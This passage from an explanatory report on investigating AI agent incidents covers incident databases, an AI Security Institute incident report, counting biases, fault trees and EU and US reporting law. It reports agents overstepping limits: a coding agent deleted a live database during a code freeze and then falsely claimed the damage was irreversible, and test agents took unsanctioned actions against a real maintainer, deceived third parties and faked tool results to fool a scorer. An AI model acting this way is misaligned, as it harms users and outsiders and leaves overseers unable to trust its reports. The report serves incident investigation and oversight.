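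Using several unrelated models can reduce the number of missed events. If two models each miss 40% of the relevant events and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 16% of events. If they miss all the same events, the second model adds nothing. No published comparison shows which case is closer to the truth for AI incidents. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich planned to repeat their measurements with a model from a different family but did not. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which came from a different developer than the attackers' models, but the company had picked it to get around the filters and did not publish a comparison with another model.

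The software benchmarks give some reason for caution. Wang and colleagues found that neither GPT-5 nor GLM-5.1, which come from different developers, solved any of the ticket service's hardest faults, while the best model solved 29%. Agreement between unrelated models would therefore be weak evidence on hard cases.

Investigators can test an analysis agent by giving it problems whose answers they already know and counting its mistakes. METR did this for its time estimates by hiding times it already knew. It describes no equivalent test for the transcript sweeps. Investigators could estimate how much a sweep misses by inserting invented examples of deception into copies of transcripts and counting how many the model finds, though invented examples may be easier to spot than real ones, as they are in failure attribution.

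*EviRCA* (2026) proposes that fixed code extract the evidence from a system's records, so that the language model does only the final reasoning. This removes one source of random error, but the model still interprets the evidence, which is the step at which Claude misread Palcuie's graphs. The code also needs checking if an AI wrote it. For example, analysis agents wrote most of the search patterns that sorted the July messages, and METR isn't fully confident that those patterns match the intended design.

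Palcuie says Claude tends to settle too quickly on a single root cause when it drafts incident reports, and that it lacks the unwritten knowledge staff have about their systems. His team tells Claude to leave a to-do note wherever it is unsure, and doesn't treat a report as official until people have resolved every note. The notes help only where Claude recognises that it is unsure, and he says it does this imperfectly. He warns that unreviewed reports can spread false accounts through a company, and that feeding them back to a model makes the problem worse.

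An analysis agent can cite the log entry behind each claim so that a person can look it up. This would expose invented events, and Wang and colleagues show that software can also check whether an agent collected a required set of evidence. But people had to decide in advance what evidence each of their 754 faults required, and nobody has such a list for a new incident. A citation also doesn't guarantee a fair description. The malicious code change did appear in the transcript, but the analysis agent still gave a misleading account of it.

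## What do incident databases and reporting rules preserve?

An analysis agent can read only the records that someone has kept and agreed to share. For most incidents, outsiders have an entry in a public database, usually drawn from news reports, and whatever the organisation involved chose or had to disclose, but no transcripts.

### How the main collections work

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) argued that companies kept repeating the same mistakes because AI had no equivalent of aviation's incident records. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event into one incident. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives totals of 5,499 reports and 1,366 incidents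 as of March 2026, about four reports per incident.

The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm, so editors can add an event before anyone has established what happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a more automated monitor. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the monitor takes clusters of articles about the same event from a news-monitoring platform. It also lists hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

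Neither the AI Incident Database (AIID) nor AIAAIC, a similar repository, was designed around agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) had to search 3,754 records from the two for relevant cases, partly by looking for "agent" and "bot" in titles. It retrieved 979 records and kept 695 after removing duplicates and unsuitable cases.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection devoted to agents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. The registry (AIR) covers flaws that researchers demonstrated as well as events that harmed someone. Kumar and colleagues disclose as a conflict of interest that their employer sells security products for agents.

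| Collection | Source of entries | Who classifies them | Information on cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public reports that people submit | Editors, with outside experts labelling some entries | Optional labels for technical causes |
| OECD monitor | Clusters of news articles | Mostly software | No required field for how an agent failed |
| AIAAIC | Public sources | Human curators | No required field for how an agent failed |
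| AIR | Advisories, research, press, legal records and other databases | One curator, then a reviewer who could see the curator's labels | What triggered the event, who acted, how independently, and which safeguards existed |

The AIID's labels for causes are informed guesses. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed them in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* so that experts could infer likely technical causes, since outsiders seldom know the exact ones. Each label is marked "known" or "potential". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody has applied any of the AIID's classification schemes to the whole database.

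AIR has a label for multi-agent systems, but the fields that Kumar and colleagues describe don't record which agent read which message. An investigator could use AIR to find similar incidents, but not to put the events of one incident in causal order.

### What the Replit entry can and cannot establish

AIR lists the Replit database deletion as AIR-2025-0061. Kumar and colleagues describe a coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. They count the event as realised harm. They label the agent semi-autonomous because it ran several consequential commands without separate approval but was working on a task the user had given it.

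An investigator could learn from this what kind of event to look for and which companies and people to contact, but not which commands the agent ran, what it had read beforehand or why the freeze hadn't blocked it. AIR lists the agent's access to tools as unknown, as it does in all 487 records. It also has too little information to analyse whether the effects of incidents were reversible. In this incident, the agent falsely told Jason Lemkin that the damage couldn't be reversed, and he later found that the rollback worked.

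An event needs at least one accessible source and a verbatim supporting quotation to enter AIR. Kumar and colleagues note that a quotation shows that the source made a claim but does not validate every detail. A news article that repeats an agent's statement could therefore meet the requirement. If four articles repeat the statement, the entry may seem well supported even though the agent is the only original source. An editor can prevent this by recording who first made each claim and what that person or agent could have observed.

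### What an institutional report adds

*Incident Report* (2026) is the UK AI Security Institute's own account of the July cyber tests in which Mythos 5 attacked an uninvolved software maintainer. It contains several things a database entry would normally lack.

| Subject | AISI's report | A typical database entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | One incident |
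| Discovery | Security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour | The date and source of the public report |
| Causes | Four contributing factors, including AISI's own decisions | A trigger or a likely technical cause |
| Contact between agents | One agent left public instructions that agents in later runs found and used | At most, a label for multi-agent systems |
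| Uncertainty | AISI did not know when the agents understood that their targets were real | A general confidence rating |

The number of runs is especially useful because it lets readers calculate rates. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained unsanctioned actions (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). A database that collects only failures doesn't count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

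AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task, open internet access without monitoring built for the test, and the lack of an explicit prohibition. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by the intended route. But the behaviour also occurred in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. An editor working from news reports could not have compared the two sets of runs.

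The report is still an organisation's account of its own mistakes. AISI said it planned to have METR carry out an independent review. The early findings also needed updating after the later experiments on Mythos 5 weakened the theory that the agent attacked because it thought its victim was simulated.

Some press coverage left out AISI's qualifications. AISI wrote that its investigation had found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, and that some actions had limited real-world effects. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the technical report's qualifier, "to the best of our knowledge". But according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions involving Anthropic and OpenAI*, AISI "stressed that none of the attempts caused real-world harm". The headline of Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* included the phrase "a heap of deception",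 although the article quoted AISI's phrase "potentially deceptive behaviours". A database entry based on either article's firmer wording would overstate AISI's findings.

Official statements can also conflict. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests* reports OpenAI's position that its model used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited. AISI listed the lack of a specific instruction against using open internet access as a contributing factor. Both could be right, because the tests used two challenges whose prompts may have differed. An investigator would need the prompt from the GPT-5.6 Sol run to find out.

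### What the counts can show

The number of incidents in a database depends on how many of them people notice, report and catalogue. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur every year, and the share that reaches a database rises from 2% to 4%. The database's yearly count would rise from 20 to 40 even though agents failed no more often.

AIR's figures show how selection can create a misleading pattern. Among its 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, the share with realised harm rises steeply with the agent's autonomy. Dividing the same records by how they became public removes most of that pattern:

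| Agent's autonomy | Harm in all records | Harm in attacks and failures in use | Harm in researchers' disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for consequential steps | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

Most records about assistants come from researchers who demonstrated a flaw without harming anyone, while most about fully autonomous agents come from attacks or failures in use. These data therefore can't show that greater autonomy is more dangerous, though it may well be. The data also depend heavily on a few publishers. One security researcher's site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises the overall share of records involving harm from 24% to 40%.

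Kumar and colleagues therefore don't treat AIR's figures as failure rates. They cite NASA's warning that its voluntary aviation reporting system can't show how often problems occur. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a reasonable minimum count of harms, because so many go unreported. But that minimum can rise because reporting improves, so it's a poor guide to trends.

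The number of incidents also depends on the unit counted. The events AISI investigated could be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. Sidhu and colleagues list the choice of unit as an open problem and ask how to count a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model. AIR records a campaign once, however many victims or files it involved, so an attack by 700 agents could count the same as a single agent's mistake.

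### Analysing one incident and analysing many

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between analysing one incident to reconstruct what happened and why, and analysing many to look for recurring causes and emerging risks. The first requires detailed technical and organisational records, while the second requires consistent categories. A form designed for comparing many incidents can leave out nearly everything an investigator needs to reconstruct one.

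The second kind of analysis also relies on the first. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts two incidents in the same group if the same specific mechanism would have detected or prevented both. In the imagined vote by agents A, B and C, a check for a backup would have prevented the deletion. At Replit a rollback was available, so the useful safeguard would have been software that enforced the freeze. The two incidents therefore belong in different groups, which nobody could tell from the outcome alone because both agents deleted databases.

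Another option is to collect only incidents that someone has already explained. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers 150 failures in systems with several interacting AI components, each with a documented root cause analysis. Two researchers recorded where each failure began, how it spread and how long it took to detect. This approach gives much better information on causes than press reports do, but it excludes failures that nobody could explain, which may include many of the most complicated ones.

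Language models could help fill in missing causes. Sidhu and colleagues describe an early attempt by Simon Mylius, whose *Root cause analysis of AI safety incidents* (2024) used them to infer possible causes from incident reports and arrange them in fault trees. A fault tree starts with the harm and works back through the combinations of events that could have produced it. For the vote, the tree is

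$$D = (A \land B) \lor (A \land C) \lor (B \land C)$$

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". The database disappears if any of the three pairs approves.

*Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024) shows how such a tree can go wrong. An engineer asked Microsoft Copilot for a fault tree of a system with three components, at least two of which had to work. Copilot included the pairs A–B and A–C but omitted B–C. The same mistake in a fault tree of the vote would make A's approval seem necessary for any deletion, when B and C could have deleted the database without A.

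Current models would probably get such a small tree right. But if a news report omits the two-vote rule, any version of the rule in the model's tree is a guess, and readers can mistake a plausible guess in a diagram for a finding. Fault trees built from public reports are better used to decide which of the records listed by Ezell and colleagues to request.

### What the law requires

As of late 2026, the main EU and US state rules require some developers to report certain incidents, but they impose much less of a requirement to keep the records that would explain those incidents.

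| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Is a cause required? | Must logs be kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The first report may be incomplete, but the provider must investigate | Yes, for at least six months, once the logging rules apply |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Under the code, yes | The code covers incident documentation, not all activity logs |
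| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | No general duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | No | No general duty |

The first row comes from the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, which also requires providers to tell the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This is roughly like protecting an accident site, except that the provider only has to give notice and doesn't need permission.

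The reporting duty in Article 73 falls under the general starting date of 2 August 2026, given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and require them to keep logs. Those rules start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On a plain reading, the reporting duty will have little practical effect until the classifications apply.

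Once it applies, the EU AI Act's *Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, including events that help identify risks. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives a six-month minimum for keeping logs under a provider's control, and appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for organisations that deploy the systems. None of these provisions specifically requires providers or deployers to keep messages between agents. The European Commission says the Act's rules apply to AI agents, but an agent must meet the ordinary tests for a high-risk system, and a general coding agent such as Replit's might never meet them.

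The EU has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents since 2 August 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce this since August 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* (2026). Companies that sign the EU's code of practice accept more detailed duties. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists a chain of events and a root cause analysis among the required contents of their incident reports. Signatories must update the authorities every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also keep their reports for at least five years, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

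California's SB 53 requires a developer to report the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies as a "critical safety incident" and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer can meet these requirements without explaining the cause. New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident when it amended the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul's office announced the 72-hour reporting deadline when she signed the act in December 2025, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

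The definition is narrow. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it covers physical injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. AISI's tests probably would not qualify, because AISI found no resulting harm and its agents mainly tried to deceive third parties. The July agents that faked tool results come closer, because they were trying to fool OpenAI's scorer. But OpenAI could still dispute whether this showed the "materially increased catastrophic risk" that the definition also requires.

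In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework as a benchmark across countries and industries. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it includes questions about whether an AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether several interacting systems were involved. The answers would help investigate a multi-agent incident, but the framework is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to keep or share the underlying logs.

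### How much to disclose

Publishing complete transcripts would let outsiders check an investigator's conclusions, which they can't do with paraphrases. It could also expose users' conversations and the names of people an agent had contacted. Removing names only partly solves this problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data meant to be anonymous. A transcript of a successful attack may also help someone repeat it, and AIR publishes only short excerpts for this reason. Before publishing its report, AISI told GitHub what the agents had left there and worked with it to remove the material.

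Developers have legitimate reasons to protect trade secrets, such as how they trained a model, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides an embarrassing mistake. If investigators press too hard for publication, companies may stop inviting them, a risk that affected some of METR's decisions about its report on OpenAI. But a report that omits whatever the company dislikes would falsely reassure readers.

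Most of these objections are to publishing records, so they are weaker reasons to destroy the records or withhold them from investigators who keep them confidential. Privacy is a partial exception because any stored copy can leak. A reasonable compromise is for the company to delete routine logs after a fixed period, keep logs connected with an incident until the investigation ends, and publish a summary that includes what it removed and why.

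Legal powers can also make investigators less dependent on being invited to investigate. Under the EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the AI Office can order operators within its remit to retain data, give access to their AI systems and explain them. It can also appoint independent experts and fine operators that don't comply. Its remit includes AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. But it can use what it collects only to apply the Act, and the amendments don't require it to publish the evidence behind its decisions, only the decisions themselves.

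An order to retain data can't recover data that is already lost. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signs of a developing incident are often scattered and easily overwritten before the provider knows that anything is wrong. For example, if the duty to preserve evidence had begun only when OpenAI recognised the July incident, it would have started two weeks too late to save the agents' earlier notes on the Artifactory server.
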